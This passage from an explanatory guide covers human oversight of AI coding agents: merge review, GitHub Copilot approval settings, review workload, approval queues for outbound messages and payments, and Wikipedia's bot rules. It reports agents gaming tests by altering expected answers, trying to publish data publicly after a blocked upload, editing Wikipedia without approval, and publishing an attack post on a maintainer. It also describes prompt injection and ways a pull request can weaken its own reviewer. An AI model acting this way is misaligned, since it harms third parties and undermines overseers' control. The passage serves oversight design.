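A single review before the merge can replace approval of every edit because the diff shows their combined effect. Suppose the agent makes 60 edits to fix a fault. Some undo earlier ones, and hardly any make sense alone. At the invented prices used for the cost rule, approving the edits one by one costs $120 in total, while one careful review of the pull request costs $30 and lets the reviewer see whether the edits work together.

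Reviewing a change before it is merged works only for effects that appear in the diff, so the commands an agent runs still need a sandbox, accounts with limited permissions, or a separate check. The diff also has to be short enough to understand, and keeping it short becomes harder as agents write more of the code.

### What passing tests leave open

Automated tests are easy to run repeatedly, so a team may be tempted to merge any change that passes them. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how often this would be a mistake. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes by AI agents without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problem reports whose automatic grader runs tests on each proposed solution.

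Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the grader. METR estimates that the maintainers would have refused to merge roughly half of the changes that passed, even after allowing for inconsistent reviewers. That allowance is large because the same maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They rejected the agents' changes for problems including poor style, damage to other code, and failure to solve the reported problem.

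The other 31 changes, which covered 27 problems, had failed the grader. The maintainers found that the grader had rejected a valid fix for only one of these problems. Failing the grader was therefore strong evidence of a fault, while passing it was much weaker evidence that a change was fit to merge.

The agents had a single attempt and no feedback, and METR doesn't conclude that they were incapable of better work. The newest model tested dates from late 2025, so current models would probably do better. Style problems don't harm customers, though they can slow later work. But weak models aren't the only cause of the gap. People write tests for the behaviour they have thought of, and an agent can pass all of them with a change that nobody wanted.

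Experienced reviewers also limit how far they trust tests. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked 239 practitioners how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation if the automated tests passed. These are the shares who answered "likely" or "very likely" for some of the types of change:

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
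|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clean-up | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Reorganising code without changing its behaviour | 52% | 20% |
| Performance | 23% | 12% |
| Sign-in and other security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The true differences between the two columns may be smaller than shown, because the question about AI always came second and also mentioned extra human explanation. The fall from the first row to the last doesn't depend on who wrote the code. Even for a colleague's work, hardly anyone would accept a change to security code just because the tests passed. The survey records what people said they would do, and it doesn't measure how many faults their caution prevents.

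One respondent had started reviewing generated tests most carefully, because they often use invented data or confirm only what the code already does. An agent that writes the code and its tests can make the same mistake in both.

### GitHub's rules for its own agent

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent takes a task, works on it in a temporary environment and opens a pull request. The rules for it are a useful model for other agents because GitHub explains the risk each rule addresses.

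Open-source projects receive code from strangers, and careful projects don't run it until a maintainer has looked at it. GitHub treats Copilot as an outside contributor too, according to its *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*. This caution is justified because the agent reads text from many sources, any of which could contain a prompt injection. Only people with write access, meaning the right to change the repository, can set the agent to work, and GitHub hides everyone else's comments from it. However, an employee can still paste a customer's email into a task, and any instructions in the email's visible text will reach the agent.

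The agent can push commits to only one branch. It can't mark its own pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it, so a mistake stays on the branch until a person acts. By default, GitHub also scans the agent's code for security faults and exposed passwords, compares new dependencies with a database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities, and runs Copilot's reviewer, which comments on the code. The agent tries to fix what these checks find before it finishes the pull request.

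When Copilot proposes a change on GitHub, someone with write access must also look at it and click "Approve and run workflows" before the tests run. Tests usually run in a workflow, a series of automated steps that may have access to passwords or permission to change the repository. Testing a change means running the agent's code, so a faulty or hijacked change could leak those passwords or misuse that permission. GitHub advises particular care with edits to the workflow files themselves, because they change what the approval will start. The full review can follow after the tests.

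GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that the person who asked Copilot for a change can't supply the required approval, so another reviewer has to approve the pull request before anyone can merge it. Without this rule, a developer could ask the agent for some code, approve it, and merge it without a colleague seeing it. The requester is also badly placed to notice that the request itself was mistaken. When Copilot runs on a schedule, GitHub applies the rule to whoever set up the schedule.

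This last rule protects a repository only if it requires approvals, so the invoicing company has to turn that requirement on. It also has to spare a second developer for each change, which is a real burden in a firm of ten.

### What GitHub has loosened

In March 2026 GitHub gave repository administrators a setting that lets workflows run on an agent's changes without a person clicking to start them. Waiting for the click delays test results for the agent and its users, and GitHub presents the setting as a way to work faster despite the risks. Its documentation warns that, without the click, unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or reach the passwords stored for workflows.

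A company can reasonably let test workflows run without a person's approval if the workflows have no access to passwords and can't change anything. Those limits must be set outside the repository's files, because an agent that can edit a workflow file could remove a limit written there.

In September 2026 GitHub began letting administrators accept approvals from Copilot's reviewer, which is a separate tool from the agent that writes the code. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* explains that these approvals count towards the number a repository requires. Repository administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve, and organisation and enterprise administrators can keep the feature off for all their repositories. If someone adds commits after Copilot has approved, GitHub cancels the approval, as it would a human reviewer's.

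GitHub's documentation still gives the cautious setting as the default in both cases, with workflows waiting for a person to click and Copilot's approvals turned off. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), a list of changes published in November, includes no change to the approval default. A company should still check its own settings, since an administrator may have changed them.

The risk of accepting Copilot's approval depends on what its review misses. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports GitHub's own estimates for three levels of review. The cheapest caught 57% of issues at a median cost of $0.19 per review, the middle one 61% at $1.18, and the most thorough 67% at $7.90.

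Suppose 2% of the agent's changes are faulty and a faulty merge costs $5,000. The expected loss is then $100 per change. If the middle level catches 61% of the faults, the expected loss falls to $39, at a cost of just over a dollar. A person who then catches half of the remaining faults saves $19.50 on average, which is less than the $30 their review costs. For a change to billing code, where a fault might cost $50,000, the same person saves $195 on average.

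The calculation is rough because GitHub counted issues of every severity, and the faults that an AI reviewer misses may be harder for people to see as well. Some may depend on knowledge that isn't in the repository, such as what a customer was promised on the phone, and a colleague might catch those easily. On these figures, the company could let Copilot approve changes to help pages and other files where a fault would do little harm, and have a person approve the rest. The survey's respondents similarly trusted tests for documentation but not for security code.

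According to GitHub, Copilot reads a repository's instructions for its reviewer from the branch under review so that people can try out new ones. A pull request can therefore change the instructions that its own reviewer follows, which is another weakness when Copilot's approval counts. Administrators should leave those instruction files out of the paths Copilot may approve, and test whether GitHub still requires a person's approval when a pull request changes both those files and files Copilot may approve. They should also test whether Copilot's approval counts on a pull request that Copilot's own agent wrote.

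GitHub's Copilot app, introduced in June 2026, has a feature that follows a pull request through its checks. It can also complete the merge if the developer allows it, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* (2026). The invoicing company therefore can't assume that Copilot never merges just because the cloud agent can't.

Anthropic's Claude Ship can approve changes under a policy that the team writes in ordinary language and stores in the repository. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports that, with the right policy and GitHub's automatic merging, a change can reach the main version without human involvement. Anthropic advises teams to start with one repository in an observe-only mode. A sensible first rule is that a person must approve changes to the policy itself.

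Anthropic runs Ship on many of its own pull requests. The company reports that its Claude Code team more than doubled its merged pull requests between June and September, while the proportion it later reverted fell by more than 40%. That is encouraging, but a team reverts only the faults it notices, and the figures don't separate the effect of automatic approval from that of other changes in those months.

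### A reviewer's order of work

Reviewers of an agent's change should start with the quickest checks, because a problem found there may let them send the change back before they begin the slower work. A good order is scope, sensitive paths, tests, new dependencies and then logic. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* suggests a similar order and about ten minutes in total, including about three to trace the most important piece of logic.

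Suppose a developer at the invoicing company gives the agent this task: "One customer's due dates have day and month swapped. Please fix." The company now has a test for due dates. The agent opens a pull request that changes 41 lines in four files, and all the tests pass.

| File | What the agent changed |
|---|---|
| Date reader | Reads every due date as month first, then day |
| Due-date test | Now expects "07/03/2026" to mean 3 July instead of 7 March |
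| Payment reminders | Uses the new date reader |
| List of dependencies | Adds an outside package that reads dates |

A colleague of the developer reviews it.

1. **Scope.** The reviewer reads the request before the diff, then compares the two. The request concerns one customer, but every customer's invoices go through the date reader. That alone is enough to send the change back with a question. The reviewer should also ask for a smaller pull request if its purpose doesn't fit in one sentence.

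2. **Sensitive paths.** The company keeps a list of files that need extra care, including billing, sign-in, workflow files, and instructions for agents and AI reviewers. Payment reminders are on it because they send email to customers, so the developer who looks after them must also approve. The company can ask for more evidence for these files too. One respondent to the survey by Rahman and colleagues would require a note on how to undo the change with every generated database migration.

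3. **Tests.** An agent whose change fails a test can get a pass by deleting the test, skipping it or altering what it expects. GitHub's guide tells reviewers to stop at any such weakening until someone justifies it. Here the reviewer restores the original test and runs it again, and it fails. The tests had passed only because the agent changed the right answer.

4. **New dependencies.** An outside package brings in code that nobody at the company has read. The reviewer asks whether the project needs it, who maintains it, and whether the name is exactly right, since attackers publish packages with names close to popular ones. GitHub's scan can't recognise a malicious package that nobody has reported yet. In this case the programming language can already read dates, so the package should go.

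5. **Logic.** The reviewer follows one value from its source to the printed invoice. The date "07/03/2026" comes out as 3 July, which is wrong for all customers but one. The reviewer then tries "25/03/2026". There is no 25th month, so the new code falls back on the old reading and leaves that date alone. If this change had gone live, some due dates would have moved by months while others stayed correct, and someone would have had to work out which were which.

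The reviewer traces the original complaint to the customer's own import file, which writes dates with the month first. The fix is a setting for that customer's imports, so the date reader can stay as it was.

GitHub's guide also recommends asking for a test that fails on the old code, because an agent that can't write one may not have understood the fault. The reviewer asks for a test that uses a line from the customer's file. On its second attempt, the agent changes the one setting and adds this test. The reviewer runs the test, sees that it fails on the old version and passes on the new one, and then approves the change.

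## Keeping review real when agents write most of the code

A review as careful as the one that caught the wrong due-date fix takes perhaps half an hour, and a team can review every change that carefully only if its reviewers have enough time. Agents let each developer produce more changes without adding reviewers. A team that falls behind can still require a person to approve every merge without the code being reviewed, because the quickest way to clear a queue is to approve changes without reading them.

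### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks what happened, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

Because developers took up AI at different times, the researchers could compare each developer's monthly output before and after they started using it. They used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in those months to remove trends that affected everyone. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept growing with use, to roughly 1.5 times the earlier level by April 2026. The unadjusted average per active developer rose from 21 pull requests a month to 44, but not all of that increase can be credited to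 AI.

Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
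| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

These are company-wide trends, which the staggered comparison doesn't cover, so other changes at the company may have contributed.

The reviewers don't seem to have become lazier. The number of pull requests tripled while the share that got commented reviews fell by about half, so the total number of commented reviews grew by roughly two-thirds. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each wrote about as many commented reviews as before, and the median stayed at about three a month. Silent approvals per reviewer doubled. A silent approval isn't always careless, since the reviewer may have read the code and found nothing wrong, or an AI reviewer may already have raised the small points. But the amount of visible attention each person gave stayed roughly fixed, and most of the extra pull requests got no comments from reviewers.

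Careful review also got slower. Among merged pull requests that received a commented review, the slowest tenth took more than about 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, up from 63 hours before the growth. The company's overall times recovered only because more pull requests skipped commented review.

### What steady reverts can show

The share of pull requests that revert an earlier one fell slightly across the company. He and colleagues also looked for later bug fixes. In the week after an AI-written pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other merges, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. These developers were more active in general, not especially in fixing bugs.

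This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because faults that visibly broke something within days would have led to more reverts and fixes. It is much weaker evidence that the lost human review was worthless. AI reviewers reached most pull requests in the same months and may have caught faults that people no longer caught. With fewer people reading closely, the company may also have missed more of the faults that would lead to a revert. He and colleagues add that their measures don't capture defects, incidents or code that becomes harder to maintain.

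The revert rate can also stay steady while the number of faults grows. If a company reverts 20 of 1,000 pull requests one month and 62 of 3,100 a year later, the rate is 2% both times, but customers have run into about three times as many faults.

### How much agent-written code people review elsewhere

Review is far less common in public projects. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. Of these, 61% had no review and AI alone had reviewed 59% of the rest, so a person had reviewed only about 16% of the total.

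Those figures mix very different projects. In repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no review, compared with 35% of the human-written ones. Based on the published counts, a person reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the others, so much of the missing review seems to come from the projects' habits rather than from who wrote the code. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as "fix" or "rebase", compared with under 2% on human-written ones.

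*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that, among agents' merged pull requests in another set of public repositories, the share without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, about the rate for human-written ones. But for 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who looked was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if not. A team should count only approvals from someone else, as GitHub does with its own agent.

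People can also keep reviewing the same share of code while paying less attention to it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied the repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. Yet by June 2026 their comments per 1,000 changed lines had fallen to 46% of the early-2024 rate, and to 36% on pull requests with traces of AI use. Longer code or AI reviewers that catch small problems first could explain some of the decline. Bodkin and colleagues treat it as suggestive, not as proof of neglect.

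*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590 more. Keeping up with the volume of code review had become harder for 56% of those surveyed and easier for 22%. About a third said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. One interviewee said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Only 9% of the people invited to the survey responded, so those with strong feelings about review may be overrepresented.

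### Sixty hours of work for forty hours of reviewers

Suppose a team has eight reviewers who can each spend five hours a week on review, for a total of 40 hours. Its developers and their agents produce 120 changes a week, which would take 60 hours to review properly at an average of 30 minutes each. The team can review only 80, so the queue grows by 40 changes a week. After a month, 160 are waiting, and a new change waits two weeks for review. If the reviewers instead divide their 40 hours evenly among all the changes, each gets 20 minutes, even those that need an hour.

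**Sort changes by risk.** The average of 30 minutes hides large differences. With invented numbers, the week might look like this:

| Risk | Changes | Time each | Review everything | Review by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, such as billing, sign-in or database structure | 24 | 60 min | 24 h | 24 h |
| Medium, such as ordinary features | 48 | 30 min | 24 h | 24 h |
| Low, such as help pages or unused code | 48 | 15 min | 12 h | 2 h, for a sample of 8 |
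| Total | 120 | | 60 h | 50 h |

Sorting changes into tiers leaves reviewers the hour that a billing change needs, but only if the team sorts correctly. A one-line change to a setting can do more damage than a long clean-up, so the tier should depend on which files the change touches and how much harm a fault there could do. The author's reputation is a less reliable guide than it used to be. Interviewees told Newman and colleagues that they used to review a trusted colleague's work more lightly, but now can't tell whether the colleague has read it. The agent that wrote a change shouldn't choose its tier, and any reviewer should be able to move a change to a stricter tier.

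**Capping open agent work.** Sorting leaves the team ten hours short of review time each week, which is 20 medium changes. The team could ask each reviewer for another hour and a quarter, or it could start less work. With a cap, an agent can't begin a new change while too many are waiting. The average wait is roughly the number of open changes divided by the number finished each week, so at 80 a week, a cap of 40 keeps the wait to about half a week. Some agents may sit idle, but starting more changes wouldn't help, because unmerged code is no use to anyone and goes out of date as the main version changes. A cap also forces someone to choose which work matters. Developers may respond by packing more into each change, so the team also needs a limit on the size of changes.

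**AI reviewers should go first.** They are cheap and don't get tired. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested several on 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request had introduced a bug that people later confirmed, but the reviewers didn't know that a bug was there. The best reviewer, running Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its top five comments 72% of the time, for about $3 and ten minutes per review. At 120 changes a week, that is about $360. The best model of five months earlier had managed 48%, so current models probably do better. On two large private repositories, the catch rates were up to 25.5% lower, partly because more of the bugs there could only be found by knowing the rest of the project.

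It is unclear whether AI review saves reviewers time. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used it had no less difficulty keeping up with reviews, and slightly more on one measure, though this may be because overloaded people are more likely to turn to AI. Somebody also has to check the AI's comments, and if the human reviewer does it, they lose part of any time saved. It is better for the author to run the AI review and deal with its comments before asking anyone else to look. Apart from AI review itself, the measure that developers in the survey most often named among their two most helpful was expecting authors to review their own work before submitting it.

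**Smaller changes can make review easier.** Nearly half of the surveyed developers found the change too large in at least half of their reviews. AI reviewers also do worse on large changes. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the odds of catching the bug fell by about 40% for each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of the change's size. Splitting a change lets the team sort the pieces separately, so a 400-line clean-up no longer hides 20 lines of billing logic. It may not reduce the total hours, because the amount of code stays the same. A reviewer who sees one piece at a time can also miss a fault in how the pieces fit together, so each piece should link to a description of the whole change.

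**The team can sample the rest.** Reading eight of the 48 low-risk changes takes two hours a week. If 5% of them are faulty, and the reader catches every fault, the chance of finding at least one is 34% in a week and 81% over four weeks. Bodkin and colleagues give the same arithmetic for their audits. A 90% chance of finding at least one failure takes 45 checks at a 5% failure rate but only nine at 25%. Sampling can therefore reveal that a whole kind of change has gone bad, but it will usually miss a single bad change, so it suits only changes the team can easily undo. Someone should draw the sample at random, because developers would tend to offer their best work.

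### Whether every merge needs a person

Newman and colleagues describe opposing policies on human code review. The company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review code, while guidelines from OWASP and from Debian, a volunteer project that makes an operating system, require human review of every pull request.

One argument for requiring human approval is that people and AI catch different faults. Of the bugs collected by Yang and colleagues, human reviewers had caught half before the merge. The best AI reviewer missed a fifth of those but found 64% of the bugs that people had missed, so the two together would have caught 82%. People were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain but worse at spotting severe bugs. An author's explanation can also mislead AI reviewers. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because the description and a code comment both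 stated what it was meant to do.

Many practitioners whose writing Agarwal and colleagues analysed hold that a team comes to understand its own code by reading it carefully, and that shallow reading makes the next review worse. Bodkin and colleagues go further and call approval without understanding meaningless. If the practitioners are right, a team that stops reading code loses some of its ability to supervise agents, even if every unread change is correct. The mechanism is plausible, but Agarwal and colleagues built their theory from blog posts and forum threads, and they say it still needs testing.

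The best case for unattended merging comes from Meta, which has merged more than 331,000 changes through a system called RADAR. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains how RADAR handles changes that Meta's agents write from preset instructions. A set of instructions qualifies only after 60 days without a production incident, and Meta caps how many of its changes can merge each day. A model then predicts how likely each change is to cause trouble, and only the safest fifth or half proceed, depending on the source's record. An AI reviewer must then find, with high confidence, that every edit is of a safe kind, such as removing unused code. The change then waits before it merges, so a person can still reject it.

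Meta reverted changes that went through RADAR a third as often as other changes, and the RADAR changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents even if nobody reviewed them. A fair test would compare them with equally safe changes that people had reviewed, and Adams and colleagues don't report that comparison. Their figures do show that Meta can identify low-risk changes in very large numbers.

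An unattended merge loses something if it replaces a colleague who reads the change. It may lose very little if it replaces a silent approval from someone with dozens of changes waiting, and it leaves that person more time to review billing code. Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports unattended merging only for narrow changes with minor consequences, and Meta's practice began close to that. It is harder to decide where to stop expanding it, and Meta has already moved one threshold from the safest quarter of changes to the safest half.

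A small company doesn't have enough history to train such a model. Even a hundred merges of one kind without an incident rule out only an incident rate above about 3%. The company can instead write a short list of permitted kinds of change, add a delay and a daily cap, and remove a kind from the list as soon as it causes an incident. The list could include new tests, but it shouldn't include edits to existing tests, as the altered due-date test showed.

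### Signs that review has become a formality

A team can find most of these signs in records it already has. Approving one spelling correction without comment is harmless, so the trend matters more than any single case.

- **Approvals grow while comments don't.** At the company studied by He and colleagues, the count of merged pull requests recorded the speed-up and missed this shift.
- **Approval comes faster than anyone could read.** Nobody reviews 600 lines in one minute.
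- **Reviewers never send anything back.** With 120 changes a week, a month without a rejection is more likely to mean that nobody is looking than that every change was right.
- **The only reviewer is the person who gave the agent the task.**
- **People's comments are mostly orders to an agent.** "Fix the failing test" can come from someone who hasn't opened the file.
- **Nobody can explain the change.** Of the developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues, 49% said authors were unable to justify a change more often than before AI, and 26% said less often. Bodkin and colleagues propose asking the people responsible to explain their work without AI help, though nobody has yet tried their full procedure. A lead developer can do a five-minute version with one merged change a week.
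- **Customers find faults that were plain in the diff.** Each one is a review that failed, whatever the approval record shows.

A team that sees several of these signs can test its reviewers, much as it would with planted permission prompts. It resubmits old changes that introduced known faults, using a branch that can't merge, and counts how many of the faults the reviewers catch. If they miss most of them, the team should give each person fewer changes to review before requiring a second approval on every merge.

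## Approving what leaves the workspace

Outbound actions, such as emails, public posts and payments, have effects outside the workspace. Most are hard to undo. A team can revert a faulty merge, for example, but can't take back an email that a customer has read. People therefore have to catch mistakes in outbound actions before they take effect.

### Drafting without sending

The standard arrangement lets the agent write a message but gives it no way to send one. At the invoicing company, a reply to the customer with the swapped due dates would go through four steps:

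1. The agent writes the reply and saves it with a tool that can only create drafts.
2. The harness places the draft in a queue. Next to the text it shows the recipient's full address, any attachments and the source, which here is the customer's complaint and the invoices that the reply mentions.
3. A named person reads the entry, then approves, edits or rejects it.
4. A separate program sends the message from an account that the agent can't use. If the text, attachments or address have changed since the approval, the program returns the draft to the queue.

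The reviewer needs to see the source because a false message can read well. For example, "We have corrected the dates on all your invoices" reads the same whether or not anyone has corrected them. The queue should also have one named reviewer, since two colleagues who share it may each assume the other has read the draft.

The queue controls only the messages that pass through it. An agent that can run commands on a machine with open network access could post the same text to a website without using the mailbox. Other tools notify people as a side effect. A comment on a shared document may reach a customer by email. Whoever sets up the queue should check every tool the agent has for such side effects.

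Even when the queue shows reviewers everything they need, they will approve some bad messages, as Yan's participants did.

### Checking the destination

When an agent pushes code, it uploads its commits to a repository on a server. Pushing to the company's private repository is routine, but pushing the same code to a public one leaks it, and strangers may copy it before anyone notices. According to Anthropic, the automated check in Claude Code therefore looks up whether the destination of a push or pull request is public, private or trusted.

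One of the company's own agents tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. Someone who had approved the report's contents a few minutes earlier might well have approved the second request too, because the report itself hadn't changed. So a draft has to go back to the queue when its address changes.

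The name of a destination can mislead a reviewer. A push command often gives its target only as "origin", which can point to any repository, and a mailing list called "team" may include an outside contractor. At the moment of sending, the program should look up the actual destination and show it to the reviewer, for example as "11 people, one outside the company".

Checking that the recipient is known doesn't catch an invoice sent to the wrong customer, because both customers are known. When the invoice is an attachment, an ordinary program can compare its customer number with the recipient's record and hold the message if they differ.

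### What a person approves

It isn't always worth reading every message. Suppose a routine reply has a 1% chance of an error that costs $30 in goodwill, and a reviewer catches half of such errors. A review then saves 15 cents on average, less than the cost of half a minute of the reviewer's time. But if the reply has an invoice attached, and there is a 0.5% chance that the invoice belongs to someone else and the leak would cost $5,000, the same review saves $12.50 on average.

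A company can choose a different control for each kind of message:

| Control | Where it fits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each message | Complaints, attachments, public posts | The reviewer tires, or customers wait too long |
| A person approves a template | Payment reminders, receipts | The right words go to the wrong people |
| A limit on amount or audience | Small refunds, replies to whoever wrote in | Small errors add up |
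| A delay before sending | Routine notices that aren't urgent | Nobody looks before the delay ends |

Templates suit messages that differ only in details such as a name or a date. A person approves the wording once, and an ordinary program fills in the blanks from the company's records, so the model can't invent a figure. The recipient list needs a separate check. The invoicing company's agent treated every customer's dates as swapped, so it could have sent a well-worded apology to all of them. Requiring a person to approve any message to more than five recipients would have stopped it.

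A company can recall a delayed message for as long as it stays on the company's own server. The "undo send" button in many email programs works this way, usually for a few seconds. That is enough time to catch a typo just after clicking, but nobody is watching when an agent sends a message at night. The company could hold the agent's routine notices until eleven the next morning and have someone review them at ten. If that person is on holiday, the notices should stay on hold.

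### Small payments and repeated ones

An article on the technology news site ITWeb suggests that a customer service agent draft replies by itself and pay refunds that meet set conditions, while a manager decides disputed or larger claims. The payment system itself has to enforce the refund limit.

A limit on each payment isn't enough. Suppose the invoicing company lets its agent refund up to $50 without review, and the agent misreads the refund policy. If it pays 30 wrong refunds of $40 a day, the company loses $6,000 in a five-day week, although every payment was within the limit. A daily limit of $200 would cap the loss at $1,000. The loss would probably be smaller, because the agent would reach the daily limit on Monday and someone would ask why. A separate limit for each customer stops people from splitting a $180 claim into four parts.

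Retrying a payment request that timed out can result in paying twice, because the first payment may have gone through. ITWeb advises having the agent first check whether it did. Having the payment system prevent the duplicate is safer. Many payment systems accept a reference number with each request and pay only once per number. The number should come from the refund case, not the attempt. Otherwise, an agent that has lost track of the first request could send another with a new number, and the system would pay again.

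### Defaults in the products

A company that relies on an app's approval prompts can lose them if the default changes. Anthropic's October switch to auto mode in most Claude apps, for example, applies to new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic says auto mode's check in Claude Code is aimed at actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. An email to a customer leaves that environment, but if the user asked for it, the check may well let it through without anyone reading the text.

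Anthropic said it would email administrators on its Enterprise plan before changing their default. A ten-person company on the Team plan should check its own settings, then test them by asking the agent to email an employee's private address and seeing whether the message waits for approval. If the agent's account can't send mail, that protection doesn't depend on the app's default.

### How Wikipedia approves bots

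Programs called bots have made repetitive edits to Wikipedia since 2002. An edit normally appears to readers at once, and any editor can revert it from the page's history. Because mistakes are easy to repair, volunteers on the English-language site approve a bot's task under Wikipedia's bot policy instead of approving each edit.

The operator has to be an editor in good standing who has experience with the kind of work the bot will do. They file a request that states exactly what the bot will do, whether it will run by itself and how fast. Other editors comment on the request. Then a member of the Bot Approvals Group, a group of experienced volunteers accepted by the community, typically allows a short trial. The operator checks the trial edits and repairs any mistakes. If the group approves the bot, the approval covers that task only, and a completely new task usually needs a new request.

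The bot has its own account, which identifies it as a bot and names its operator. The operator must repair any damage the bot does. It normally makes no more than 20 edits a minute. Many bots have a stop button that other editors can use if something goes wrong. Administrators can block a malfunctioning bot, and they can block an unapproved one without prior discussion.

This process suits programs that repeat one operation. If a program replaces one outdated link with another and gets 50 edits right, it will probably get the next 5,000 right too. If an AI agent gets 50 edits right, its error rate could still be as high as about 6%, and it may behave differently after its operator changes the model. With rare exceptions, the policy also bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, including spelling corrections. Current models would make fewer mistakes correcting spelling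 than the older programs, but operators also give them much harder edits.

The invoicing company could treat payment reminders the same way. One employee would own the task, and a colleague would approve the first 50 messages. The sending program would limit how fast messages go out, and anyone in the company could stop it.

### An agent without approval, and a new rule

In March 2026 an AI agent edited Wikipedia under the name TomWikiAssist without bot approval. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* says that it ran on Claude through OpenClaw and created several articles. Volunteers who check new articles recognised from the style that they were AI-generated. After the volunteers raised the issue, the agent disclosed that it was an AI agent, and an editor blocked the account. On its blog, which Gizmodo quotes, the agent called the block "fair" because it hadn't applied for approval.

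An editor had also posted a string of characters that makes Claude models stop responding. It worked the first time but failed a few days later, apparently because the operator had changed the agent's code. Like Yue's messages to her email agent, the string was only text for the model to process. The block worked because Wikipedia's servers enforced it, but only on Wikipedia, and the agent went on to publish posts about the editors elsewhere. The Wikipedian also points out that an agent can edit at a human pace, so rules designed to catch fast bots can miss it.

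On 20 March, Wikipedia volunteers adopted a stricter rule on AI-written text, 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports. The old rule barred only new articles generated from scratch, according to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026). Editors now can't use language models to generate or rewrite article text, with two exceptions quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). A model may suggest basic copyedits to an editor's own writing, but the editor must review them and they can't add content. It may also help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia.

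Wikipedia restricted what people may submit after its editors struggled to keep up with reports about AI text. A model can produce a paragraph in seconds, but a volunteer may need half an hour to check it against its sources. A software team can similarly cap the number of changes its agents have open. In June, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales said in AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says* that AI wasn't trustworthy enough to edit directly. He thought agents could still usefully alert editors to news they would otherwise miss.

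An approval process directly controls only the operators who apply. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported unapproved edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), none were on pages that general readers see. Because operators can act without applying, Wikipedia also needs people who look for unapproved agents and block them.

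### The post about a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, declined it. The project requires a human in the loop for new code, and the maintainers had reserved this task for beginners. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reconstructs how this happened, partly from a later statement by the agent's anonymous operator.

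The operator had authorised publication in advance. By their own account, they had told the agent to set up a website and blog frequently, so that they could read what it was doing instead of getting messages. When the agent told them about comments on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me", in effect telling it not to ask for approval.

The operator says they didn't order the attack and didn't read the post before it went up. If so, no person saw it before it was public. Shambaugh can't verify this. He puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the post, and 5% that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. GitHub's records of the agent's activity fit the operator's account. Shambaugh found that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the post eight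 hours into that period.

If the agent acted without direction, a careful reviewer checking a queue could have stopped the post with a few minutes' reading. If the operator wanted the attack, a queue would have made no difference, because the operator would have approved the post.

The agent ran in a sandbox with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. These measures did not protect Shambaugh, because the harm came through a blog that the operator had deliberately let the agent use.

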